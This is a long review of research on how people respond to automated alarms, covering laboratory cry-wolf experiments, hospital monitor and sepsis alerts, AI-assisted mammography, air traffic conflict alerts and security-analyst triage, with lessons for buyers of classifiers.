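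Dixon and colleagues then ran a more sensitive experiment with 32 students, who steered with a joystick while watching a single hard-to-read gauge. The gauge left its safe range, which counted as a failure, in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught every failure but also gave 32 false alarms, and a fourth group's gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. False alarms reduced compliance, but misses did not. After a true alarm, students with the false-alarm-prone system took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.41 seconds with the perfect system and 0.37 seconds with the miss-prone one.

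The false-alarm-prone system never missed a failure, so students could trust its silence completely. Yet in the seconds before any alarm, the students who used it steered worse than those with the perfect system. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms reduce reliance too. One possible reason they give is that people notice a false alarm at once but may never notice a miss, and so come to regard the whole system as error-prone.

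But this alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always between five and twelve seconds after the start. Students who glanced at the gauge early may have been preparing for an alarm they had good reason to expect. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation and cited as evidence against it that these students took longer than the others to decide once the alarm sounded. The delay doesn't rule out the explanation, since a student who looked early could still want to look again.

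Manzey and colleagues found no such spillover. In Experiment 2, students with a PPV of 10%, meaning that nine in ten alarms were false, still left nearly all green lights unchecked, because 98% of the green lights were right. Manzey and colleagues concede that the experiments were not designed to test this point. Wickens and Colcombe's results also suggest no spillover, since their student pilots did better at the joystick task with the lower threshold. A designer can therefore assume that false alarms will reduce compliance, but has to measure their effect on reliance. Harm to reliance is perhaps most likely when alarms are so frequent that people wait for the next one.

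### How people settle into a habit

Most of these experiments report averages over a block of trials, which can hide learning. Schuler and Yang's *Adapting to Imperfect Automation* followed 41 university students through 100 trials of ten seconds each. The students kept a circle centred with a joystick and looked for human figures in photographs from a simulated drone, but could see the display for only one task at a time. An automated aid announced "danger" or "safe". Its alarms were right 70% of the time and its all-clears 84% of the time. Nobody told the students these rates, but they saw their results after every trial.

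In the first 25 trials, students followed 29% of the alarms without looking at the photographs. In the last 25, they followed 54% without looking. The share of all-clears they accepted without looking rose from 44% to 65%. Their steering scores improved, but their scores for finding people stayed the same. They used the aid to free time for steering, which may be exactly what a busy unit wants but would disappoint a buyer who expected the aid to find more targets.

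The average of 54% again describes hardly anyone, because by the end about 16 students accepted more than 90% of alarms unchecked and about 15 accepted fewer than 10%. Schuler and Yang's measure counts only unchecked acceptance, so a student who looked at the photographs after every alarm and then reported every real person would score zero. They say that the second group discarded the aid, but its low scores could also come from careful checking. Telling the two apart requires a record of what people looked at.

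An acceptance trial of a new classifier should therefore run until users' habits have settled, and should report results for each person. A buyer who saw only the first quarter of this experiment would have concluded that users check most alarms, but by the last quarter they left more than half unchecked.

### Why alarms go unanswered

An analyst who leaves an alarm unanswered may have learned that such alarms are usually false, may have stopped noticing the signal, or may have no time to respond. The first explanation, sensible discounting, has the best experimental support. Getty and colleagues judged their participants' strategies to be essentially optimal for the bonuses and penalties on offer. Wiczorek and Manzey asked students, apparently the same 56 as in Experiment 1, to estimate how many alarms were true and to rate their trust in the alarms. Response rates correlated much more strongly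 with the estimates (0.65) than with the trust ratings (0.35), and trust did not explain the link between estimates and responses. Trust was lowest at a PPV of 50%, where an alarm is least informative, and was higher at 10%.

The students overestimated a PPV of 10% and underestimated PPVs of 70% and 90%. In Meyer's 2001 experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, people also made less than optimal use of warning information, whether or not the warnings were valid.

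Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated signal, whatever the signal means. It should therefore reduce responses over time even when most alarms are true. In Experiment 1, responses declined at low PPVs but rose at high ones, and in Experiment 2 students ignored fewer alarms in the second block than in the first. Schuler and Yang's students also became more willing to follow alarms. But these people heard alarms for only about half an hour, while nurses hear them for years. To isolate habituation, an experiment would have to vary the number of alarms over weeks while keeping the PPV the same.

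The evidence on lack of time comes mainly from Experiment 4 and from Bliss and Dunn (2000), who found, according to Manzey and colleagues, that a heavier workload strengthened the cry-wolf effect. Wickens and Colcombe's pilots also responded more slowly when steering was harder. But workload and discounting are not fully separate. The overloaded students dropped checks mostly where the alarms were nearly always false or usually true, and kept checking at a PPV of 30%. Time pressure seems to have made them discount more sharply.

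Each cause needs its own remedy. Suppose that analysts ignore forest alarms, of which 10% are true, but answer desert alarms, of which 90% are true, on both quiet and busy days. They are discounting, so a louder sound or a new colour for the box would not address their reason for ignoring the forest alarms. The unit needs a higher PPV in forests, an easier way to check, or a clear order to check forest alarms anyway, with an explanation of how much harm a missed launcher could do. Where people cannot check alarms and misses are very harmful, Manzey and colleagues recommend a binding rule to respond to every alarm.

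If analysts answer fewer alarms of both kinds over the months, but answer more again after a holiday or a change of signal, habituation is the more likely cause. In that case even true alarms add to the problem, so the unit should reduce the total number of alarms or vary the signal. If response rates fall only when the queue is long, the cause is overload. Fewer side tasks or more staff will then help, but retraining analysts to "trust the system" will not.

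Buyers can make the discounting problem worse by choosing a classifier that raises too many false alarms. Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, asked people in a laboratory how much they would pay for warning signals with different error rates. When the event was rare, their offers did not fully reflect the rising cost of false positives. Neither attitudes to risk nor poor skill with Bayes' rule could fully explain this. A procurement officer with the same tendency would pay too much for a classifier that often raises false alarms.

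### The 70% estimate

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon combined the results of earlier experiments to estimate how reliable an aid must be to help. According to Schuler and Yang's summary, Wickens and Dixon estimated that automation may not be worth using if it is right less than 70% of the time. Wickens and Colcombe put the limit at about 75%, and add that people may keep depending on an aid below the limit even when they would do better to ignore it.

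The experiment by Dixon and colleagues shows that an alarm's effect depends on the kind of errors it makes as well as its overall reliability. Both of their imperfect alarms were right in 60% of trials. Students using the alarm prone to false alarms detected failures less accurately than students with no alarm, as the estimate would predict, while students using the one prone to misses did not differ significantly from the unaided group.

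How people respond also depends on whether they can check the alarms. At the lowest base rate in Manzey's experiments, the alarm system was right about only 61% of containers, but students who could check its alarms made almost no wrong decisions about them. The experiments had no unaided group, so they can't show whether the students would have done even better without the system.

The 70% estimate is a reasonable warning against poor aids when events are about as common as non-events, but it means almost nothing for rare events. "Reliability" here is the share of all cases that the aid gets right. Setting A in the imagery example gets 98% of tiles right with a PPV of 4.5%, and a program that never raised an alarm would get 99.9% right but find no launchers. A unit that searches for rare targets should instead compare how people perform with and without the classifier, on the same pictures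 and in the same number of hours.

### From students to working analysts

A student who ignores an alarm in these experiments loses a few points. Manzey and colleagues note that their equal penalties for both errors may have encouraged students to ignore alarms, so professionals who fear missing a real problem may respond to more of them. They add that complying took only a few clicks. If complying meant shutting down a plant or diverting a drone, people would probably do it less readily, even with a high PPV. Age may also matter. Schuler and Yang report that McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2011) found that workload affected how much younger adults complied with an aid, but not how much older adults did.

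The low base rates of real work make the laboratory findings on reliance a much weaker guide than those on compliance. A PPV of 10% in the laboratory is not so far from the 4.5% of setting A, so the compliance findings are at least a plausible guide. Misses, however, were far more common in the laboratory. Even in the condition with the most trustworthy silences, one green light in 50 was wrong, and during practice a buzzer announced each miss that a student accepted. At setting A, about one unflagged tile in 20,000 hides a target, and no buzzer tells the analyst about it. Students learned to doubt the silences because they experienced misses, but analysts will hardly ever experience one, so they will probably rely on silence more than any student did, including in places where the classifier has become worse.

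Feedback also made the PPV easy to learn. After 100 practice trials with a buzzer, the students in Manzey's experiment could estimate it fairly well. An analyst who never finds out whether an alarm was correct has much less to learn from, and may base an estimate on a few memorable cases.

Trained classifiers also differ from the laboratory alarms in that their errors tend to fall on particular kinds of input, such as farm sheds in snow. Manzey and colleagues presented the errors in random order, so students who had no way to check could not tell a true alarm from a false one. People who notice a classifier's pattern of errors can do better than they would by answering every alarm or none, because they can dismiss the sheds and answer the rest. They can also learn the wrong pattern and dismiss a real launcher parked beside a shed.

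## What hospital and air traffic records show

Short experiments with students can only suggest how people respond to alarms at work. Researchers have compared alarms recorded in hospitals and air traffic control centres with what staff did next.

### How many hospital alarms need action

A bedside monitor tracks readings such as heart rate, breathing and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when one leaves its set limits. Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded more than 2.5 million alarms from 77 adult intensive care beds over 31 days. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 187 per bed per day were audible. The researchers examined 12,671 alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% of them false.

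Alarm counts differ widely between hospitals, partly because hospitals set different limits and researchers count different things. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (Fernandes, Miles and Lucena, 2020) cites an average of 350 alarms per bed per day at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, and 771 in one of its intensive care units. Outside intensive care, a child can set off up to 152 alarms a day, according to *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit*.

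Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 40 patients at a children's hospital to find out how many alarms mattered (*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, 2015). Half the patients were in intensive care and half were on a general ward. Research assistants, and then a physician, reviewed the alarms one by one. They called an alarm valid if it correctly described the child's condition, and actionable if it was valid and also led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation.

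| Alarm type | Intensive care: valid | Intensive care: actionable | Ward: valid | Ward: actionable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood oxygen | 83% | 39% | 24% | 2% |
| Heart rate | 95% | 1% | 87% | 0% |
| Breathing rate | 81% | 14% | 48% | 1% |
| All clinical alarms | 76% | 13% | 39% | 1% |

On the ward, 87% of the heart-rate alarms were correct, yet none of the 266 needed any action. These were nuisance alarms, and a better sensor would not have removed them. By contrast, three-quarters of the ward's oxygen alarms were wrong about the child's condition, so a better sensor could have helped. The percentages probably describe patients with frequent alarms better than average patients, because the researchers first approached nurses whose patients had recently set off the most alarms.

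The difference between "wrong" and "needing no action" also helps to explain the statistic, common in papers on alarm fatigue, that 80% to 99% of hospital alarms are false. Fernandes and colleagues, citing a single earlier publication, apply this range to alarms that are "false or clinically insignificant". Ali and Alharbi (2024), in *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, give 85% to 99% for the two kinds combined. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* gives 86% to 99.5% and calls them all false. The 85% to 99% range matches a 2013 safety notice from the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals. The notice estimated that this share of alarms needs no clinical intervention, a much wider category than false alarms.

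In an older study by Lawless, summarised by Fernandes and colleagues, staff in a children's intensive care unit recorded 2,176 alarms in a week. About 68% were false, and another 26% came from staff handling the patient. Only 5.5% led to a change in treatment. Depending on the wording, one could report that 68% of the alarms were false or that 94% were unimportant. The gap was wider in Bonafide's intensive care unit, where 24% of alarms were invalid but 87% needed no action. Even perfect sensors would have removed less than a third of the alarms that needed no action there, so treating the 87% as a false-alarm rate would overstate the benefit of better sensors.

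### What makes nurses respond

Bonafide and colleagues also measured how long nurses took to enter the room, or look in through a window or door, after a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician inside. The median was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward. They grouped the alarms by how many non-actionable ones the same child had set off in the previous two hours (fewer than 30, 30 to 79, or at least 80). In both units, nurses responded more slowly as this number rose.

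The cry-wolf effect predicts this, but the study had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or for how ill each child was. The study also counted only earlier alarms from the same child. A nurse who has heard 80 pointless alarms from one restless toddler can sensibly take that toddler's next alarm less seriously and still hurry to the child next door.

In 2017 Bonafide's team published a larger study from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, with 38 nurses, 100 patients and 11,745 alarms, as HealthDay's *Nurse, What's Taking So Long* reports. Only 50 of the alarms were important enough to need action. This time, the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) lists the circumstances that did:

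| Circumstance | Faster response | Slower response |
|---|---|---|
| Type of alarm | Lethal heart rhythm: 1.2 minutes | Any other: 10.4 minutes |
| Patients per nurse | One: 3.5 minutes | More than two: 10.6 minutes |
| Nurse's experience | Under a year: 4.4 minutes | A year or more: 8.8 minutes |
| Child in the complex care service | Yes: 5.3 minutes | No: 11.1 minutes |
| Earlier alarms that needed action | Yes: 5.5 minutes | No: 10.7 minutes |
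| Family in the room | No: 6.3 minutes | Yes: 11.7 minutes |

Most of these circumstances are reasonable clues to whether a child is in danger. A child who needed help earlier may need it again, and a parent at the bedside can call out. Bonafide told HealthDay that the nurses' "intuition was correct", and no delay endangered any of the 100 patients. This is reassuring but rather weak evidence, because so few alarms needed action. If one such alarm in 20 led to harm, there would still be about an 8% chance of seeing no harm in 50 of them.

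The number of patients per nurse looks more like a measure of overload, although hospitals also tend to give the sickest children their own nurse. Nurses in their first year responded twice as fast as more experienced nurses, who may have learned which alarms they could safely leave, or whose response may have been dulled by years of noise. Counting the alarms from the previous two hours cannot distinguish these explanations. Researchers would have to follow the same nurses for years and check whether they became slower to respond to important alarms as well.

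Nurses can choose more carefully which alarms to answer if they can find out about an alarm from a distance. In *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) studied ten premature babies in a Dutch intensive care unit with private rooms and recorded 5,451 critical alarms on camera. When no nurse was in the room, one came within 90 seconds for 26% of the alarms. Most alarms stopped before anyone could have got there. The median alarm for low blood oxygen lasted ten seconds and the median for a slow heartbeat lasted six, while the nurses who came took about 55 seconds.

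Compared with low-oxygen alarms, the odds that a nurse came were about one and a half times as high for slow-heartbeat alarms and about a third as high for ventilator alarms. Every extra 20 seconds an alarm sounded raised the odds by 15%. Differences between the babies explained 30% of the variation in response. Nurses came less readily to babies with chronic lung disease and more readily to those with an acute illness such as a blood infection. In a questionnaire, nurses reported that they first looked at their handheld devices and used other information, including the baby's history, to decide whether to go.

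This resembles the two-stage decision that Manzey's students made when they could check an alarm. The ward nurses in Bonafide's 2015 study had much less information. A text message gave them the room number and the word "monitor", so to learn more they had to find another screen or walk to the room.

Joshi and colleagues counted an alarm as clinically relevant if a nurse responded to it, so their study cannot show whether nurses failed to respond to alarms that mattered. It does show that nurses did not respond at random. Fernandes and colleagues repeat a claim that nurses who think 10% of alarms are true will respond to about 10% of them, which is the probability matching that Bliss found in students. But a nurse who chooses alarms by type, duration and patient may also respond to 10% of them without probability matching.

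### What nurses say about their own fatigue

Much of the research on alarm fatigue relies on questionnaires rather than observing responses to alarms. Michels and colleagues found 16 uses of questionnaires in the studies they reviewed, and only six of observation or direct measurement. Ali and Alharbi's survey of 216 nurses in Makkah, Saudi Arabia, is typical. On their scale, 62.5% of the nurses had a medium level of alarm fatigue and 8.3% a high one, and 56% said false alarms had reduced their trust. Nurses who reported that more than 70% of alarms needed no action had an average fatigue score of 35, compared with 28 among those who put the share below 30%.

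The same nurses supplied both figures, so mood may partly explain the link between them. A nurse worn out by alarms may also remember more of them as pointless. The score also doesn't measure how quickly nurses responded. In Joshi's unit, nurses said they did not get more alarms than they could handle, but they responded to only about a quarter of the critical ones within 90 seconds. Many also said they responded faster when parents were in the room. In Philadelphia, camera footage showed that nurses took almost twice as long when family was present. The hospitals may really have differed, but a questionnaire alone could not have established that.

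Observational studies can also mislead, because their results depend on what they count as an effective response. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* classed only 39% of responses to intensive care alarms as effective before nurses received a manual on managing alarms, and 47% afterwards. An effective response meant that a nurse checked the alarm, interpreted the signs and dealt with the cause or told a doctor. Silencing an alarm without investigating it counted as ineffective, so a nurse who correctly recognised a nuisance alarm by its sound and turned it off would be counted as responding ineffectively.

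### Sepsis and deterioration alerts

An ordinary bedside alarm compares one reading with a limit, while newer hospital classifiers combine many entries in a patient's record into a score. Several are designed to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a model that Epic, a large supplier of hospital record software, had sold to hundreds of American hospitals. They ran it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 involved sepsis.

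At the study's threshold, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a false-positive rate of 17%. With a base rate of just under 7%, Bayes' rule gives a PPV of 12%, which matches the study's result. The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays and still missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Rarity and the choice of threshold only partly explain this poor result, because the model was also weak at distinguishing stays with sepsis from those without. In a randomly chosen pair, one of each kind, it scored the sepsis stay higher only 63% of the time. In signal detection terms, this is a d' of about 0.5, compared with 3.7 for the classifier in the imagery example.

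The PPV also overstates how useful the alerts would have been, because doctors had already recognised many of the cases and would have learned nothing new from an alert about them. Only 183 of the patients the model correctly flagged had not received antibiotics in time, and staff would have had to look at about 38 flagged patients to find one of them.

Alerts can nevertheless save lives when hospital staff know how to respond to them. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that introduced a sepsis alert in 45 Saudi wards at randomly assigned times. The alert used a simple rule based on blood pressure, breathing rate and mental state. Among about 60,000 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was about 15% lower with the alert, after statistical adjustment.

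*Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti and colleagues, 2025) reports an American trial of similar size that tested a machine-learning classifier. The system detects signs of worry in nurses' notes and in how often nurses take measurements, and shows each patient's risk as green, yellow or red. Patients in the units that used it had a 36% lower risk of death but were 25% more likely to have an unplanned transfer to intensive care. The extra transfers may have been part of the benefit, if staff moved patients in time.

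Both trials measured the alert together with what the staff did about it. This is the right way to test whether a system is worth installing, but it doesn't show how many alerts staff ignored. The results also can't be used to defend the older Epic model, which used different information and a different detection method.

### Radiologists and AI in breast screening

Wrong advice can also lead experts away from the right answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. For each mammogram, they saw a suggestion that they believed came from an AI system, and 12 of the suggestions were wrong.

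When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct in 20% of cases, those with moderate experience in 25% and the most experienced in 46%. No patient depended on the answers, so the radiologists may have been less careful than at work.

In the largest randomised trial of AI in breast screening, AI support increased cancer detection with almost no rise in false positives. The MASAI trial included about 106,000 women in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In one group, an AI system scored the mammograms. Those with low scores went to one radiologist and those with high scores to two, and the radiologists could see the score and marks on suspicious areas. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported 6.4 detected cancers per 1,000 women in the AI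 group, compared with 5.0 in the other group. The false-positive rates were 1.5% and 1.4%, and radiologists in the AI group had 44% fewer readings.

The experiment and the trial are compatible. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment got a wrong suggestion for nearly a quarter of the images. If a system is wrong much less often, people who follow it too readily can still do better overall than people without it, despite doing badly on its errors. A trial's average result can obscure those errors, so a hospital that adopts such a system needs to know which cancers it tends to miss.

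In breast screening, a cancer that both the system and the radiologists overlook often causes symptoms before the next screening round, and a doctor then diagnoses it. The trial's final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, put the rate of these interval cancers at 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference was too small to show that AI reduced them, but the results ruled out a large increase. Few users of classifiers have such a useful check on cases that raised no alarm.

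### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

En route controllers guide aircraft between airports and keep them a minimum distance apart. Their software projects each flight path and raises a conflict alert when two aircraft are about to come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, expected a cry-wolf effect among controllers because it was a contributing cause in some accounts of mid-air collisions. They examined aircraft tracks around 495 alerts to determine whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed course and how soon.

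Of the alerts, 45% were false, with a range from 28% to 58%. Centres with more false alerts also had more alerts without a response, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that controllers there ignored true alerts or took longer to respond. A conference paper from the same project, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, reports that 47% of 497 alerts at five facilities were false, and that losses of separation were no more common where false alerts were more common. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before an alert sounded.

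*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), compared radar data with voice recordings for 607 conflict alerts at en route and terminal facilities. En route controllers did not respond to 62% of these alerts, and terminal controllers, who handle aircraft near airports, did not respond to 44%. Of the aircraft that did receive a response, 67% received it before the alert. Wickens commented on the analysis, so the two projects are not wholly independent.

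Many alerts also went unanswered because a response would have been useless. About half of the aircraft in the en route alerts had a special status, such as military aircraft in airspace set aside for them, and controllers had often arranged their movements in advance. Nearly a third of the en route alerts lasted 12 seconds or less. A controller needs about 11 seconds just to talk a pilot through a manoeuvre, so these alerts ended before a response could have taken effect.

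When an alert did prompt a controller to give an instruction, the median delay was 88 seconds. Allendoerfer and colleagues suspect that the controllers were waiting to see whether the conflict would resolve itself, since changing a flight path creates work and can cause new conflicts. In a study of nurses, a similar delay might be interpreted as alarm fatigue. For warnings that an aircraft was too low, the median delay was only 38 seconds, which suggests that controllers adjusted their response to the urgency.

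The share of these alerts counted as unnecessary depends on the definition. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (2008) gives 62% for en route conflict alerts and 44% for terminal ones, the same as the shares that received no response. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate 81% to 87%. Adding the cases in which the controller had already acted reproduces their range. Such an alert may be true, and would count as true when calculating PPV, but the controller already knows about the conflict.

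Treating an unanswered alert as unnecessary assumes that the controller was right not to respond. The FAA's error database supports this assumption, as it shows no operational error in any of 1,573 conflict alerts. But serious errors are rare, and zero cases in 1,573 is statistically compatible with a rate of up to about one in 500. The FAA commissioned the report because controllers seemed not to have responded properly in several recent incidents. Allendoerfer and colleagues warn that nuisance alerts may desensitise controllers, though their records contain no accident or error that happened this way.

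Wickens and colleagues found no cry-wolf effect, and an important reason is probably that controllers could see the traffic for themselves. When the flight paths made a conflict hard to visualise, controllers relied more on the alerting system but complied less with its alerts. They apparently waited for the alert when it was hardest for them to judge whether it was true. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the general algorithm needed no substantial change, but that designers might modify the system to help with these conflicts.

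Training and rules may also have helped. Under FAA procedures, controllers are to "evaluate the reason for the alert without delay and take appropriate action". But every controller in the study had training and worked under such rules, so comparing them cannot show how much the training or the rules contributed.

The laboratory results gave no reason to expect a strong cry-wolf effect here. The PPV was between 42% and 72% (28% to 58% of alerts were false), and controllers could quickly check an alert against the radar picture.

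Some controllers have much less reliable alarms. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li (2024) examined 315 short-term conflict alerts in West African upper airspace and found that 313 were false, a PPV below 1%. The American findings offer little reassurance about centres with alarms this unreliable.

### A disabled warning and a rule to obey

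Managers sometimes respond to nuisance alarms by switching the system off. On 6 August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801 hit a hill while approaching Guam's airport at night, and 228 of the 254 people on board died. The radar system at Guam included a minimum safe altitude warning, which alerts controllers when an aircraft is dangerously low. The FAA had suppressed it for nearly all of the radar's coverage area to stop nuisance warnings.

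In *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (2000) attributed the crash mainly to the crew's handling of the approach and listed the suppressed warning as a contributing factor. A simulation showed that the system would otherwise have alerted the controller about a minute before impact, which might have left time to warn the crew. Suppressing the warning stopped the nuisance alerts but raised the miss rate in the suppressed area to 100%. The people who suppressed it could not judge each aircraft separately, as a controller can by glancing at the radar before ignoring an alert.

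Aviation takes the opposite approach with the cockpit collision-avoidance system, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is dangerously close. In July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen, in southern Germany. The system told the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. A controller, unaware of these commands, told the Russian crew to descend, and they obeyed him. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

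International rules now explicitly require pilots to follow the system's command even if a controller says the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Manzey and colleagues recommend this kind of binding rule. Pilots have only seconds to react, and the two aircraft's systems coordinate their commands, so each crew depends on the other to obey. An unnecessary climb usually does little harm, but the rule would be much harder to defend if each false alarm made a pilot shut down an engine.

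### Where many false alarms reduced response

Nurses in Bonafide's first study responded more slowly after many useless alarms, while controllers kept responding to true alerts. The settings differed in too many ways to credit the controllers' training for this difference. Only 1% of the ward alarms needed action, while about half of the conflict alerts were true. The controllers also had the traffic on a screen in front of them, whereas the nurses were outside the room with an uninformative text message.

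Comparisons within one workplace are more useful. In Philadelphia, nurses reached patients with a lethal-rhythm alarm in 1.2 minutes, though nearly all the other alarms around them were useless. The lethal-rhythm alarms were not necessarily more accurate, since all five alarms for critical heart rhythms in the 2015 study were false. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that nurses came quickly because of what would happen if the alarm were true. Many false alarms therefore need not weaken the response to every kind of alarm, if people can tell the most serious kind from the rest.

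Removing useless alarms should help where people lack time or cannot tell the alarms apart, but the gain is easy to overestimate. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018) had 30 nurses and nursing assistants care for mannequins in a simulated ward. Half worked with the default setting, which produced 18 alarms. The other half had a setting adapted to the patient, which removed seven alarms that needed no action. Participants addressed 69% of the alarms at the default setting and 87% at the adapted one, where they also made fewer errors and reported a lighter workload.

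But both settings had the same eight actionable alarms. Someone who answered only those eight would have answered 44% of all alarms at the default setting and 73% at the adapted one, without behaving any differently. The lower error rate and workload are better evidence that the adapted setting helped. A hospital that tries a quieter setting should therefore compare how many actionable alarms staff answer, and how quickly, before and after the change.

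## Security analysts and screeners who search for rare threats

Network security analysts and airport screeners, like nurses who respond to patient alarms, work through queues in which almost everything is harmless. Unlike nurses, they are looking for a few people who deliberately try to look harmless. Of all civilian jobs, theirs are probably the most similar to an imagery analyst's.

### How a security operations centre triages alarms

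A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers for intrusions. Its detection tools check network traffic and computer logs against rules, such as a string of text typical of a known attack, or against a record of normal behaviour. A central program combines the tools' output with other information, such as which machines have known weaknesses, and raises an alarm. A junior analyst then makes the first check, called triage.

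One common alarm goes off when somebody logs in from Seattle and, half an hour later, from New York. The analyst checks whether the person was probably using a virtual private network, which can make a user appear to be in another city, and whether a run of failed log-ins suggests that someone was guessing passwords. If the analyst finds an innocent explanation, they close the alarm. Otherwise they escalate it to a senior colleague, who looks for related events on other machines and works out what the intruder did. A closed alarm may get no further review, so the analyst may never learn that closing it was a mistake.

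In his master's thesis, *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, Roden (2019) gives figures for the University of North Carolina Wilmington, where he worked as an analyst. The monitoring system there flags about 10,000 "notable behaviors" and raises about 100 alarms a day, but only two to four real incidents occur.

Escalating an alarm does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) describe such a case in *99% False Positives*. In 2013, a new detection tool at the American retailer Target spotted malicious software meant to steal customers' card data. Analysts in Bangalore escalated the alarm to a team in Minneapolis, which did nothing. The tool could have deleted the software automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have doubted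 the alarm, though they have no direct evidence of this.

Many false alarms come from crude rules. Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed 21 staff from seven centres, and one described a customer who sells a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a command for deleting part of a database, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The analysts could not switch the rule off, because a real attacker might use the same words. Other false alarms come from changes nobody told the analysts about. One centre investigated a flood of unfamiliar traffic and traced it to a new security tool that colleagues had installed.

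*Ruling the Unruly* (2025) identifies several features of detection rules that create needless work. Some rules look for an indirect sign of an attack, repeat the same alarm without limit, or don't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. People also write broad patterns to catch more attacks, but these create more work, just as lowering a threshold does. This trade-off is not always necessary, since one centre reduced its workload without losing coverage by following better design principles.

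### What "99% false positives" means

The title of the study by Alahmadi and colleagues comes from an estimate one lead analyst made in conversation: "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives." In the researchers' separate survey of 20 practitioners, one put the share of real threats at one in 100 and another at 50 in 200. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper about automating triage, nevertheless cites the study as empirical research that found false-positive rates close to 99%.

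The interviewees also used "false positive" for two things. Sometimes they meant an alarm with no security event behind it. More often they meant what one of them called a benign trigger, in which a rule correctly matches activity that turns out to be legitimate. For example, a rule may detect an outdated version of Java that a company keeps because its older programs need it. This is a nuisance alarm, like the heart monitor's alarms for the sleeping runner. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that benign triggers make up most of the 99%, but that conclusion also rests on what staff remembered.

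In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alarms from an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. About 49% were benign triggers, at least 27% came from failed attacks, and only 0.01% were associated with successful attacks. The positive predictive value (PPV) is therefore 0.01% if only a successful attack counts as a true alarm, and at least 27% if any attack does.

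The centre had a security team of nine and received at least 24,000 of these alarms a day. If all nine had spent eight hours a day only on triage, they would have had about 11 seconds for each alarm. From 2020, the centre handled some alarms automatically by blocking the addresses involved.

Successful attacks may have been easier to spot than one would expect from the figure of 0.01%. An intruder who broke into a database server in November 2021 set off about 1,100 alarms, mostly by using the server to try to log in to other machines. The team could have ignored hundreds of these alarms and still caught the intrusion. However, four of the 11 successful attacks in those four years could not be detected from the network alarms at all. A unit that judges a classifier should therefore count attacks, or launchers, as well as alarms.

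### The "Cry Wolf" experiment

To find out how false alarms affect judgement, Roden built a simulated alarm system called Cry Wolf. Each participant judged 50 alarms about impossible travel, like the one from Seattle and New York, and chose whether to escalate each one. Half the alarms were false for one group, and 96% were false for the other. Roden analysed the results of 51 people.

| | 50% false alarms | 96% false alarms |
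|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 26 |
| True alarms per person | 25 | 2 |
| Share of true alarms escalated | 84% | 98% |
| Share of false alarms not escalated | 68% | 74% |
| Share of escalations that were true | 75% | 17% |
| Average time | 14.0 minutes | 19.3 minutes |

The fall from 75% to 17% comes from the mix of alarms, not from worse judgement. If the first group had judged the second group's alarms as it judged its own, only about 10% of the alarms it escalated would have been true. The second group was slightly better at recognising false alarms.

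Roden suggests that people who see many false alarms learn what normal activity looks like, so a real attack stands out. The 98% is weak evidence for this. It comes from 52 judgements, one of them wrong, and half of the 52 concerned an alarm that Roden had designed to be obvious. The first group had to recognise 24 other true alarms, many of them presumably harder.

The extra time is also hard to interpret. Roden mistakenly put a whole class of 20 students in the 50% group, and most of the volunteers, who tended to work more slowly, ended up in the other group. Only two participants had a background in cyber security, and both were in the 50% group.

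The experiment suggests that people can keep judging alarms carefully for 20 minutes when nearly all of them are false. But participants had to answer every alarm and had nothing else to do, unlike the students who ignored alarms in the laboratory studies.

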